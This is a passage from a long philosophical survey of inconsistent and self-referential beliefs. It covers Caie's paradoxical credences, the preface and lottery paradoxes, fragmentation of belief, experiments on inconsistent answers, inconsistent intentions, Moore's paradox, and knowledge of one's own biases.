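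But Caie has changed the usual test, which counts credences as irrational if some alternative would be more accurate *however things turned out*. By that test, credences of 0.5 in C and 1 in not-C are irrational, because 0.25 and 0.75 would be less inaccurate both if C were true (1.125 against 1.25) and if it were false (0.125 against 0.25). Caie replies that this comparison is misleading, because anyone who adopted the second pair would make C true and so have an inaccuracy of 1.125. Caie argues that people should therefore consider only the situation that their own credences would bring about.

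This reply makes choosing a belief rather like choosing an act, and an example from Greaves shows the danger. Emily can see a child playing on the grass, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If she is certain that the child on the grass is there, each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out. If she is certain that there is no such child, all ten will come out. In the first case, her best credence about each of the ten is 0.5, so her total inaccuracy is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. In the second, she can be certain that all ten will come out, so her total inaccuracy is only 1, from her mistake about the child on the grass. If her credences are judged by the situation they bring about, she should be certain that the child she can see is not there.

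Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein would say that Emily is judging her beliefs by their effects, as if they were acts, when she should judge them by how well they fit the world. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) shows that Caie's test has other strange consequences. In some cases it requires people to have credences below 0, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences. It can also require them to be wrong about their own credences, which is awkward for Caie because he gave up coherence to preserve self-knowledge.

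Campbell-Moore suggests that people should instead ask how accurate a set of credences looks from the point of view of their current ones. This avoids bribes like Emily's, but doesn't give Alice a stable answer. If her credence is 0.5 and she knows it, she can see that she won't get the promotion, so a credence of 0 looks best. Once her credence is 0, a credence of 1 looks best. The criticism therefore weakens Caie's case for incoherence, but doesn't provide a coherent alternative for someone who knows her own credences perfectly.

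Another argument for coherence has a similar difficulty. Bas van Fraassen derived the laws of probability from the principle that it must be possible for a rational person's credences to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often things happen. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains that Caie uses the same kind of sentence to draw unwelcome results from this principle.

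### Declining to have a precise credence

Bowen argues that someone in this position should suspend judgement about C, and represents suspended judgement with a set of credences, such as all those from 0.3 to 0.7. A single credence of 0.5 wouldn't count as suspending judgement, since it leads back to the problem. Each member of the set can be coherent, so suspending judgement departs much less from the laws of probability than being half confident that something is true while certain that it is false.

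The solution seems less satisfying for Alice's promotion. Her boss has to decide, and if suspending judgement doesn't count as having a credence below 0.5, Alice won't be promoted. She can work this out, and is then under pressure to lower her credence, which would get her promoted.

A proposition can also refer to suspended judgement, such as "either my credence in this proposition is below 0.5 or I suspend judgement about it". If a person suspends judgement about it, the proposition is true, and she can see that it is. Bowen expects this "revenge" problem and answers that it should be indeterminate what attitude she has to the new proposition. But a further proposition can then refer to indeterminate attitudes, and Bowen gives the same answer at a higher level. These answers may be consistent, but it is hard to say what someone who followed them would believe.

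In *Paradox and Belief*, Caie had suggested changing the logic. The argument about C assumes that a person's credence either is below 0.5 or isn't. Some philosophers respond to the liar paradox by denying that every statement is either true or has a true negation. Caie argued that anyone who denies this should also deny it for statements about what people believe. Coherence and self-knowledge would then be compatible, but this would require a rather surprising view of people's minds.

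### Knowing one's credences approximately

A less drastic solution is to let people be slightly uncertain of their own credences. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a reasoner considering a statement that is true if and only if the reasoner gives it a probability below 0.3. The reasoner gives it a probability of almost exactly 0.3, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the actual probability it gives is slightly lower and a 70 per cent chance that it is slightly higher. Similarly, Alice could have a credence of about 0.5 and think it equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below 0.5. Her credences would be coherent, and she would be only very slightly wrong about them.

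The market-like reasoner of *Logical Induction* treats its future probabilities similarly. Conditional on its future probability for such a sentence being exactly 0.5, it gives the sentence a very low probability. Conditional on that future probability being only extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), reasoners of this kind learn the patterns in their own probabilities with an error that shrinks towards zero, so they can avoid the paradox without being ignorant of their own minds.

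Caie objects that it would be odd if rationality *required* people to have imperfect access to their own beliefs. Roush's point that people needn't know their credences perfectly doesn't answer this, because rationality could permit imperfect access without requiring it. So Caie may be right about an ideal agent that could tell its credence of 0.5 from one of 0.4999. But Alice can't detect such a difference in herself, and the argument gives her no reason to be both certain that she won't get the promotion and half confident that she will.

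Approximate self-knowledge doesn't deal with every paradox of this kind, however. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, considers a sentence L equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0":

1. It is irrational to give any credence to "L, and the rational credence in L is 0", which resembles a Moore sentence. So the rational credence in this conjunction is 0.
2. The second half of the conjunction is equivalent to L, so the whole is equivalent to "L and L", which is just L. So the rational credence in L is 0.
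3. That is what L states, so we have proved L.
4. But the rational credence in something we have proved is not 0.

Being unsure of one's own credences doesn't help, because L is about which credence is rational, not which credence anyone has. Allowing incoherent credences, as Caie does, doesn't help either, because the argument never adds a credence in a sentence to a credence in its negation. Schechter lists several ways out, all with drawbacks. One is to reject the principle in step 1, but that principle is only a very weak ban on epistemic akrasia. Another is to say that L has no rational credence, but then no degree of confidence is right for some apparently meaningful sentences.

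## Going on with inconsistent beliefs

People often have inconsistent beliefs about ordinary things, though sentences like Schechter's rarely trouble anyone outside philosophy. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, recounts how the philosopher Tamar Gendler forgot her wallet, borrowed money from a friend at a conference, and then looked for the wallet to put the money in. For a moment she seems to have believed both that she had the wallet with her and that she didn't. She corrected herself once she noticed, as most philosophers think people should. Caie would let people keep incoherent credences in a few sentences about themselves, but other philosophers think that people may knowingly keep inconsistent beliefs about almost anything.

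### What is wrong with a contradiction

Inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, so anyone who has them is wrong about something. In classical logic they also entail everything. Suppose Ana believes both that the bid is due in the morning and that it isn't:

1. The bid is due in the morning.
2. So either the bid is due in the morning or her colleague is a giraffe.
3. The bid is not due in the morning.
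4. So her colleague is a giraffe.

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every claim, a principle logicians call explosion. Contradictory beliefs also make it hard to act. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, ask how people would manage their hygiene if they believed that their bathtub both was and wasn't full of snakes. People with contradictory beliefs are also easy to exploit. If Ana is sure that the bid is due in the morning, she should be willing to pay $9 for a ticket that pays $10 if it is. If she is also sure that it isn't, she should be willing to pay another $9 for a ticket that pays $10 if it isn't. She will have spent $18 to get $10, whichever is true.

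Logics that block explosion are called paraconsistent. Johnston mentions one of them, Graham Priest's LP, in which a sentence can be both true and false. If "the bid is due in the morning" is both, then lines 1 to 3 are also both true and false, but line 4 can still be simply false, so LP rejects the last step. This means giving up a very useful kind of inference. People who know that their keys are in the kitchen or the car, and find that they aren't in the kitchen, normally conclude that they are in the car. This inference has the same form as the argument about the giraffe, so LP doesn't allow it in general.

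Revising beliefs also works differently in a paraconsistent logic. Under AGM, people must stop believing ¬p before they add p, because a set containing both would contain every sentence. In a paraconsistent logic, they can add p first. Abe, who believed that the Liberals would support the steel subsidy, could accept the news that they won't, keep both beliefs while he looks into the matter, and drop one later. He would break AGM's rule of Consistency, but he could still follow a weaker rule against believing everything. The logic doesn't determine which belief he should drop, or which ticket Ana should buy.

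### The author who expects a mistake

Blocking explosion makes inconsistent beliefs less harmful, but doesn't show that it is ever reasonable to have them. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) gives the best-known argument that it can be. An author believes every claim in her new book. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. She knows her beliefs can't all be true, but each of them seems reasonable.

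Suppose that the book makes 100 independent claims and that her credence in each is 0.99. Her credence that they are all true should then be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so she should be about 0.63 confident that at least one is false. Whether she should *believe* this depends on how much confidence belief takes. On the "Lockean" view, which Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, discusses, it is rational to believe something if and only if it is rational to be confident enough of it. If 0.6 is enough, she should believe that the book contains a mistake. If belief takes 0.9, a book of 100 claims is too short to create the problem, but one of 230 claims would do.

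Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, considers how she could try to make her beliefs consistent. If she deleted the remark in the preface, she would be overconfident. If she deleted claims until a mistake was unlikely, the book would be very short. (She could keep only ten claims if she wanted to be 90 per cent sure of having made no mistakes.) She could also check everything again, which is sensible until the checking takes more effort than it is worth.

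Makinson's original solution was that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set isn't. He admitted that this has the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that the author must change her beliefs to have a rational set. The later paper allows that the set may be rational.

### Adding beliefs together

A popular reply to the paradox is that belief is not closed under conjunction, so someone who believes p and believes q need not believe "p and q". The author can then believe each claim without believing that they are all true, and she never has to believe a single contradictory sentence. Henry Kyburg, who called the habit of always combining beliefs "conjunctivitis", drew the same lesson from a lottery with a million tickets and one prize. You may believe of each ticket that it will lose, but you shouldn't conclude that they will all lose.

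Never combining beliefs would be worse. If you believe that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair, you need both beliefs to conclude that whales have hair. People who refused to combine beliefs could accept every premise of an argument and ignore the conclusion.

Makinson's compromise is to treat conjunction as a "lossy" rule, like compressing a digital photograph. Each use may lose some probability, but there is a limit to how much. The chance that a conjunction is false is never greater than the sum of the chances that its parts are false. If each of n claims has a chance e of being false, then

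chance that all n are true ≥ 1 − ne

If two claims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that both are true is therefore at least 0.98. For ten such claims, the probability that all are true is at least 0.9, but for a hundred the formula gives a lower bound of 0. The author can safely combine a few of her claims in an argument, but not all the claims in her book.

The same formula shows why small inconsistencies are harder to excuse. If n beliefs are inconsistent, the chance that they are all true is 0, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 1. Someone with coherent credences therefore can't be more than 0.5 confident of each side of a contradiction, or more than two-thirds confident of each of three inconsistent claims. If belief requires confidence above 0.9, any inconsistent set of their beliefs must have at least eleven members. So the preface case does not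 justify believing both that a shop is open and that it is closed.

One might still object that high confidence isn't belief. Littlejohn agrees that belief takes something more, but thinks inconsistent beliefs can be rational. Suppose that all but one of the prisoners in a very crowded yard attacked a guard, and Uncle Vic was in the yard. He almost certainly took part, but it would be unreasonable to blame him on that basis. It would be reasonable to blame him if Aunt Agnes wrote that she saw him do it. Littlejohn is interested in the kind of belief that can justify blame or grief, and statistics alone don't support that kind of belief.

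Suppose you receive 100 letters from reliable relatives, each reporting a different death. You are 0.95 confident of each letter, so you expect about five to be mistaken, but it is rational to believe each one and to grieve. A reliable source then tells you that exactly one letter is mistaken. Your beliefs are now inconsistent, but your confidence in each letter should rise to 0.99. It would be strange if you had to give up your beliefs because you learned they were more accurate than you expected.

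Martin Smith disagrees. He imagines 100 people carrying televisions out of a shop during a riot, where the till shows that only one of them paid. If a court could convict one of them, it could convict them all, and it would then knowingly convict an innocent person. Littlejohn replies in part that convicting anyone here would mean relying on bare statistics. It also seems relevant that courts convicting on good testimony know they have convicted some innocent people over the years, but don't conclude that they should release everyone.

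### Keeping conflicting beliefs apart

Unlike the author, people often don't realize that their beliefs are inconsistent. Some logicians who study inconsistent data keep classical logic but allow only a consistent part of the data as premises in any one proof. According to the theory of fragmentation, people's minds do something similar.

Johnston describes a case that Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo adapted from David Lewis. Andy thinks Charing Cross Road runs east to west when he is on foot, but north to south when he is on the train, because the train takes a misleading turn. He stores the two beliefs in different fragments and uses only one at a time. He can therefore find his way on foot, and he never has both beliefs available as premises for an unrelated conclusion, such as one about giraffes.

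Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose fragmentation as a theory of how memory works. On their account, people store what they learn mainly by the setting where they learned it, and returning to that setting makes it easier to recall. People automatically correct a contradiction within a fragment but may never notice one between fragments.

Some of the evidence comes from a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, in which people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message placed cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next one retracted this. Over 90 per cent of the participants who read this immediate correction later recalled it, but 90 per cent still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire. For example, one person who was asked what might have caused toxic fumes answered "Burning paint". Bendaña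 and Mandelbaum infer that the participants believed both messages and that different questions activated different fragments. But someone asked to explain toxic fumes may mention the only explanation that comes to mind without believing it.

If something activates both fragments at once, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect the person to reconcile them, through a process they call Merge and describe as speculative. The person deletes or deactivates the weaker belief, or moves it to another fragment, where it is less likely to come up. Moving the belief only postpones the problem, since the person might think of both beliefs again.

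### What people do when they see the clash

In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo tested whether people correct inconsistent beliefs when they hold them in mind together. They asked each of 500 American adults one of four sets of three questions, such as: "Do whales have hair?", "Are whales mammals?" and "Do all mammals have hair?" Half the design used this order, so that people answered the question about whales' hair before anything reminded them of the relevant facts, and the other half reversed it. People could answer "I don't know", which discouraged guessing, and the researchers never counted a set with that answer as inconsistent.

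In the original order, 20.5 per cent of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 per cent in the reverse order. Everyone then saw their three answers together and could change any of them. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to do so. Of the 83 people who made a change, about 70 per cent changed an answer that caused an inconsistency, although they didn't have to say what their new answer would be.

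People might give inconsistent answers without having inconsistent beliefs, because they interpret a question differently after seeing the others. Sommer and Lombrozo therefore ran a second experiment, with 274 people, that also included questions designed to produce this effect. For example, people may agree that all ducks lay eggs, meaning all kinds of duck, and then deny that male ducks do. Afterwards, the researchers asked people why they had or hadn't changed their answers.

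| | Questions like the whale ones | Questions like the duck ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Changes by these people that were towards consistency | 97% | 92% |
| These people blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| These people blamed their interpretation of the question | 56% | 87% |

The difference in blame suggests that the whale questions often revealed inconsistent beliefs. But more than half of the people who answered them inconsistently blamed their interpretation of the questions. Only 8 per cent of all participants gave inconsistent answers, decided to change them and blamed the answers themselves. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate of how many had inconsistent beliefs. Even some of that 8 per cent may have been guessing that whales are hairless because whales look hairless.

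Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragmentation explains their results. If people store beliefs by topic, all three beliefs about whales and mammals should be in one fragment, where the contradiction would not survive. If each fragment holds a single belief, the theory explains very little. They suggest that inconsistency needs no special explanation, because people check only the beliefs they have in mind and could not check all their beliefs against each other. A truth table for just 100 independent statements has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, more than a million trillion trillion.

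Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that fragments depend on where people learned things, and that someone might have learned about mammals at school and about whales at an aquarium. But on both theories, people make corrections when they have the conflicting beliefs in mind together.

### Once the agent has noticed

People who are deliberating have usually noticed the conflict, so they can't rely on keeping the conflicting beliefs apart. Beliefs about oneself may be especially hard to keep apart from others. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that people store copies of beliefs such as "I am a reliable person" in almost every fragment. If Ana's belief that she keeps her resolutions is stored this way, she will think of it whatever else she is thinking about.

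Makinson suggests two criteria for tolerating a known inconsistency. The smallest inconsistent group of beliefs should be large, and removing the inconsistency should mean losing a lot. The author's beliefs meet both criteria, but Ana's meet neither if she has decided to accept and therefore believes she will, while also believing from her record that she will refuse. Only two of her beliefs conflict, and she would lose little by suspending judgement about what she will do.

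Ana might reasonably leave the inconsistency unresolved for a while. Johnston points out that some inconsistencies are never worth resolving, such as one you picked up from a lecture on welding if you will never weld anything. Others have to be resolved by a deadline, and Ana's is one of these because her colleague is waiting.

Johnston goes further and argues that people can sometimes rationally reason with two inconsistent bodies of belief at once. One kind of conflict Johnston discusses, based on an example of Marušić's, involves someone who has resolved for the fourth time to give up smoking. But the smoker, much like the marathon runner, can take their poor record into account when planning without believing both that they will smoke again and that they won't.

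Ana's self-doubt is more like the author's. If she thinks a few of her late-night conclusions are wrong, she can still believe this one, just as the author can believe each claim in her book. But according to Littlejohn, it isn't rational to believe something if it belongs to a large set of similarly supported beliefs and you expect more of them to be false than true. So if Ana thinks most of her late-night conclusions are wrong, she should give this one up, unless she is a level-splitter.

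### Intentions that can't all succeed

In *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, Goldstein (2016) argues that inconsistent intentions can be rational too. In his example, Susan wants to visit 20 cathedrals in Europe and plans each visit in detail, but she can afford only 19 tickets. She knows that strikes and special events will almost certainly prevent at least one visit, so she keeps all 20 plans and also intends to skip at least one cathedral.

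Goldstein thinks that this is rational, and that Susan's case counts against combining two rules:

- Noncontradiction: people should not intend to do something and also intend not to do it.
- Agglomeration: people who intend to do one thing and intend to do another should intend to do both.

If Susan obeyed Agglomeration, she would intend to visit all 20 cathedrals. Since she also intends not to visit all of them, she would violate Noncontradiction. Goldstein gives up Agglomeration and proposes that intentions come in degrees, as credences do. Each of Susan's intentions to visit a particular cathedral can then be strong even though her intention to visit all 20 is weak.

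Giving up Agglomeration may seem less strange if there are other cases where intending something doesn't mean intending everything it entails. Beddor and Goldstein's *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* argues that rationality requires people to intend the means to their ends, but not all the foreseen consequences of what they intend. For example, someone who intends to drive to work need not intend to wear out the tyres.

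But people need to combine their intentions because they have to carry them all out with the same time and money. Van Zee and Doder's condition, that an agent must believe it can carry out all of its intentions together, rules out Susan's plans. The plans are also riskier than the author's beliefs. If each visit has a 10 per cent chance of falling through, independently of the others, there is about a 12 per cent chance that all 20 will go ahead and Susan will arrive at the last cathedral without enough money for a ticket. The author, by contrast, can believe all her claims for the rest of her life without having to do anything that requires them all to be true.

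One could therefore say that Susan intends to visit each cathedral only if she can still afford it. Bratman similarly holds that a video game player who shoots at two targets but can't hit both intends only to *try* to hit each one. Goldstein finds this plausible for two targets but less so for 20 cathedrals, since it is hard to believe that Susan doesn't intend any of the visits she has planned so carefully.

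Even if Goldstein is right, this doesn't help Ana much. She might reasonably intend to refuse each of 50 late requests this year while expecting to give in to one of them. But if she decides to accept tonight's request while still intending to refuse it, she will violate Noncontradiction, which no one in Goldstein's example has to do.

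## Inconsistent reports about one's own mind

If Ana decides to accept but still expects to refuse, given her record, she might tell her colleague, "I'll help, but I probably won't." If the colleague asks what she thinks of the bid, she might add, "I believe it's worth an exception, and I don't believe it." Both remarks would confuse the colleague. Some remarks that sound this bad are nonetheless consistent, and philosophers have learned most about them from an example by G. E. Moore.

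### Why Moore sentences sound absurd

Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It's raining, and I don't believe that it is." It is just as absurd to assert "It's raining, and I believe that it isn't." Philosophers call the first remark omissive, because the speaker admits to lacking a true belief, and the second commissive, because the speaker admits to having a false one. Both remarks can be true, so neither is a contradiction. Moran points out in *Authority and Estrangement* that everyone is always in both situations, since everyone is ignorant of some facts and wrong about others. By contrast, Ana's "I believe it, and I don't believe it" can't be true if "believe" means the same thing both times.

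Many explanations appeal to what people do when they assert something. Moore thought that people who assert something imply that they believe it, so the second half of the remark denies what the first half implied. A bolder explanation is that "I believe it's raining" is just a cautious way of asserting that it's raining. The commissive remark would then amount to "It's raining, and it isn't", a disguised contradiction. Moran rejects this view. "My wife thinks I'm in Oslo" clearly describes the wife's state of mind, and it would be strange if she couldn't use the same word to describe that state herself.

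Explanations based on assertion also have trouble with silent thought. Someone who thinks, "It's raining, and I don't believe that it is," seems just as confused as someone who says it aloud. According to Williams (2015), in *Moore's Paradox in Speech*, Sydney Shoemaker held that explaining why the belief is absurd would also explain why the assertion is. Williams (2023), in *A unified treatment of Moore's paradox*, argues that each needs its own explanation. Lying supports Williams's view. If a liar who knows it's dry says, "It's raining, and I don't believe that it is," the remark is absurd even though nothing is wrong with the liar's beliefs.

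### The weakest logic that rules them out

The usual explanation of why it is absurd to believe a Moore sentence, like the one about the rain in Lund, is that the sentence can be true, but not while the person it describes believes it.

Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, asks how much a logic of belief has to assume in order to exclude such beliefs. The starting point is an ideal believer who believes every logical truth and everything that follows from her beliefs, and who never believes a contradiction. This is not enough, because she could still believe a Moore sentence. Requiring her to notice all her beliefs (positive introspection) would solve the problem, but Rieger shows that a weaker rule will do:

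B¬Bp → ¬Bp

In words, if she believes that she doesn't believe p, then she doesn't believe p. Rieger calls the resulting logic K5c. It excludes the omissive belief as follows:

1. Suppose she believes "p, and I don't believe p".
2. Then she believes p, and she also believes that she doesn't believe p.
3. By the rule, she doesn't believe p, which contradicts step 2.

The rule also excludes the commissive belief. If she believes "p, and I believe not-p", she can infer that she doesn't believe p, because she believes that she never believes contradictions. She then has the omissive belief, which the rule excludes. But some logics exclude the commissive belief and allow the omissive one.

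Rieger also proves that K5c excludes every other sentence that is consistent but can't be true if believed. Any logic of this kind that excludes them all, he shows, must contain K5c. So an ideal believer can avoid Moorean beliefs without noticing everything she believes, as long as she never denies a belief she has. But K5c allows her to believe "It's raining, but I don't believe that I believe it's raining." That can be true even if she believes it, though it sounds almost as odd.

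The result also depends on combining separate beliefs into one, which the preface paradox gives us good reason not to do. In Rieger's logic, believing the two halves of a Moore sentence separately is the same as believing the whole, so banning Moorean beliefs also bans mistakenly denying that one has a belief. Without that assumption, we could find the whole sentence absurd and still forgive the mistaken denial.

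In *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, Barnett argues that the paradox doesn't show that rationality forbids mistaken beliefs about one's own beliefs. Suppose you believe that your mother loves you, but several psychologists tell you that you don't really believe it. Perhaps you should believe them, even though they are wrong. Barnett doesn't rest the argument on this case, because experts could just as easily mislead you about logic. But the case does suggest that a false belief about one's own beliefs can be as reasonable as any other false belief.

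### Avowing a belief and attributing one

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) uses the term "avowal" for the answer people give when they say whether they believe it's raining by considering the weather. People can also attribute a belief to themselves from evidence about their behavior, as they would with anyone else.

Moran describes a woman in therapy who becomes convinced, from her own behaviour and her analyst's interpretations, that she believes someone betrayed her. But when she considers whether he did, she can't settle the question, or she concludes that he didn't. If she can't settle it, she can consistently report, "I believe he betrayed me, but I can't tell you whether he did," because the first half is about her and the second is about what he did.

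If she concludes that he didn't, her report becomes a commissive Moore sentence: "I believe he betrayed me, and he didn't." This is still consistent and could accurately describe her situation. But if she sincerely believes that he is innocent, and the evidence about her is right, then her beliefs about *him* contradict each other.

She could avoid this result by withdrawing the claim that she feels betrayed. Moran replies that she would need a reason to let her avowal outweigh everything else, since it is only one piece of evidence about what she believes. Georges Rey suggests that there are two kinds of belief, those we avow and those that explain our behaviour, just as there are two kinds of stone called "jade". Moran objects that her two beliefs would then no longer conflict, so Rey's suggestion would not explain the conflict.

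More accurate information about herself wouldn't cure her. Moran imagines that she could read her own mind instantly and without error, but still couldn't avow what she found there. If someone proved that the man was innocent, she could agree and add that this had no bearing on what she believed. She lacks a belief that responds to her reasons. Moran's account explains why avowal matters, but it fits some beliefs better than others. Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, finds it inadequate for beliefs that people don't form by deliberating.

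### "I will, but I probably won't"

A similar distinction applies to intentions. Moran discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who announces, "I am going to bed at midnight." According to Anscombe, the reply "You won't, for you never keep such resolutions" doesn't contradict this, but "You won't, for I am going to stop you" does. The announcement expresses an intention, so only an opposing intention contradicts it.

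Moran adds that the speaker still can't reply, "True, I never keep them, but I'm going to bed at midnight." Other people may also want to rely on what the speaker announces about the future. This is why "I'll help, but I probably won't" is a poor answer to Ana's colleague, who has a bid to finish and needs to know whether to ask someone else.

Ana could report the same two attitudes without inconsistency by saying, "I've decided to help, but I usually back out of late work." Moran would still be wary of this answer. One of his main examples is Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to stop. When the gambler looks to his resolution for protection, he finds only the memory of an idea and a feeling. He wanted the resolution to keep him from gambling, but it will do so only as long as he stands by it.

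Moran thinks people in this position can evade responsibility in two opposite ways. They can dismiss their record, as if deciding again had erased it. Or they can treat their future conduct as a purely factual matter, which their friends know as much about as they do and can plan around. Ana would avoid both if she admitted her record and opened the file while her colleague was still on the phone.

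### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose that at ten o'clock Ana says, "I believe the bid is worth an exception," and at half past she says, "I don't believe it is." There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What is true of Ana | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Change of mind | She had the belief at ten and lost it by half past | She can say what changed, and her behaviour changes with her answer |
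| Error about herself | She was in the same state throughout, and one report is false | Her reasoning, feelings and behaviour all fit the other report |
| Divided belief | Some of her dispositions fit one report and some fit the other | Her behaviour keeps varying with the situation, even after she notices |
| Real contradiction | She accepts both reports about the same moment and in the same sense | She stands by both when she considers them together, and relies on both |

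Before choosing among these, her colleague should check what she meant. She may have avowed a belief at ten and described her gut feeling at half past, shifting between meanings as some people did when they answered Sommer and Lombrozo's questions about whales. It would help to ask her about the bid instead of about herself, and then to see whether she starts work on it.

A real contradiction in this sense should be rare. People can have contradictory beliefs about a bid or a betrayal and accurately report having them. But nobody can both have and lack the same belief, so someone who stands by reports of having it and of lacking it must also be wrong about herself.

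### People who act against what they profess

Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes three people who are hard to classify:

- Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment. This affects her grading.
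- Kaipeng accepts the Stoic argument that death is not bad, but trembles on the battlefield and mourns his friends.
- Ben reads that a bridge on his route to work will be closed for a month. He sets out towards it the next day, and again the day after.

Ben comes closest to changing his mind, since he seems to lose the belief when he gets into the car and recover it at the bridge. Juliet's case can't be explained this way, because she can undervalue a Black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion, so both attitudes are present at once. Schwitzgebel also asks what she believes while mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. If her belief depends on the situation, there seems to be no answer.

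Perhaps Juliet is wrong about herself. David Hunter would say that people like her have the belief they disown. Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman would say that Juliet does believe in equality, and that her other reactions come from something besides belief, which Gendler calls "alief". Gendler's main reason is that beliefs respond to evidence and aliefs don't. Schwitzgebel replies that habits often respond to evidence too. For example, after you start parking in a new place, you may walk there from the office without thinking. Considered judgements can also resist evidence, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up Juliet's judgement even if good evidence against it appeared.

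Schwitzgebel also denies that Juliet has two contradictory beliefs. On his account, to believe something is to have a broad set of dispositions to act, feel and reason as if it were true. Nobody can closely match both the dispositions of someone who believes in racial equality and those of someone who rejects it. Juliet partly matches each, so it isn't quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. Schwitzgebel compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Its owner can call it stable when lending it to a child for games, but not when lending it to a friend who has a dissertation to print. Similarly, it would be fair to say that Juliet believes in equality if you were choosing sides for a debate, but not if you were a Black student deciding whether to take her class.

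This is a kind of divided belief, but it differs from fragmentation, in which Juliet would have two complete beliefs stored separately. Fragmentation may fit Ben's case, since he makes his mistake in a particular setting and corrects it when reminded. It fits Juliet's less well, because her conflict may persist even when she knows all about her bias and tries to correct it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would expect her to reconcile the two beliefs when she has both in mind.

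On Schwitzgebel's view, "I believe it, and I don't" is a clumsy but understandable thing for Juliet to say, and she would do better to describe when she reacts in each way. His practical reason for preferring such descriptions is that people who equate their beliefs with their considered judgements can too easily conclude that they have no prejudices. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "believe", but it can't by itself show that Gendler's account of the mind is mistaken.

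### Whether it is irrational not to know what one believes

Many people, perhaps unlike Juliet, don't know about their own biases. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, cites experiments in which people favoured some résumés over others that differed only in the racial associations of the name. Roush follows Ramsey in treating a credence as a disposition to act, so people can be wrong about their credences just as they can be wrong about what they would do in a crisis.

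Many philosophers think that this kind of ignorance is irrational. *Smithies on Self-Knowledge of Beliefs* (2022) discusses Declan Smithies's view that rational thinkers know all their beliefs. The standard argument for a similar view in probability theory is that people who don't know their own credences will accept bets that guarantee them a loss.

Suppose someone's credence in a claim is 0.7, but she is only 0.8 confident that it is 0.7. She should be willing to sell, for $8, a ticket that pays $10 if her credence is 0.7. Her credence is 0.7, so she pays out $10 and loses $2. According to this argument, she was bound to lose.

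Roush replies that if she were 0.8 confident that a coin under a cup had landed heads, and it had, she would lose the same amount by selling a ticket on it. That would show only that she didn't know how the coin had landed. To be irrational in the relevant sense, she would have to lose *however* things turned out, and she would have kept the $8 if the coin had landed tails. Likewise, she would have kept it if her credence had been 0.6. We need to hold fixed only her 0.8 confidence about herself, because her price for this ticket depends on it. This answers the possible objection that we have to hold all her credences fixed because they determine which bets she accepts.

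Another argument relies on a rule called Self-Respect. On the supposition that your credence in q is x, your credence in q should be x:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

Suppose she is certain that her credence is 0.9, but it is really 0.6. Self-Respect then commits her to 0.9 as well as 0.6, and a bookmaker can profit from the difference. Roush accepts this but blames the rule, and proposes a replacement:

P(q | P(q) = x) = P(q)

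On this rule, her credence remains 0.6 even if we suppose it is 0.9, so there is only one set of odds to exploit. The idea is that merely having a credence is no reason to have it. The rule applies only when she has no other relevant beliefs about probabilities. If she has evidence about her own reliability, Roush's earlier rule for self-doubt can still require her to change her credence.

It follows that a person with coherent credences can be confident that it's raining and also confident that she isn't confident of it. Roush concludes only that the laws of probability don't explain what is wrong with this, not that it is rational. Rieger's logic forbids the corresponding beliefs, but Rieger defends the logic by appealing to the aim of avoiding false beliefs, which is more demanding than avoiding a sure loss.

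Roush also argues that uncertainty about one's beliefs can be useful. Imagine someone who is hiring and may have a hidden belief that women are less competent. If she is certain that she is unbiased, she takes no precautions. If she is uncertain, she hides the applicants' names, which has a small cost but, let us suppose, completely removes the effect of any bias. In Roush's illustration, the first number in each sum is the value of the hiring decision, and the second is what she gains or loses by being right or wrong about herself:

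| | Certain that she is unbiased | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She is unbiased | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| She is biased | −2 − 1 = −3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

With these numbers, uncertainty is better on average if there is more than a one in three chance that she is biased. The numbers are only illustrative, and most of the benefit comes from hiding the names, which an employer could require of everyone, however sure they were of themselves. Juliet could also cover the names on her students' essays before she grades them. She sometimes tries to correct her bias by interpreting Black students' comments generously, which can turn into condescension. Covering the names would avoid that, and she could do it without first settling what she believes.
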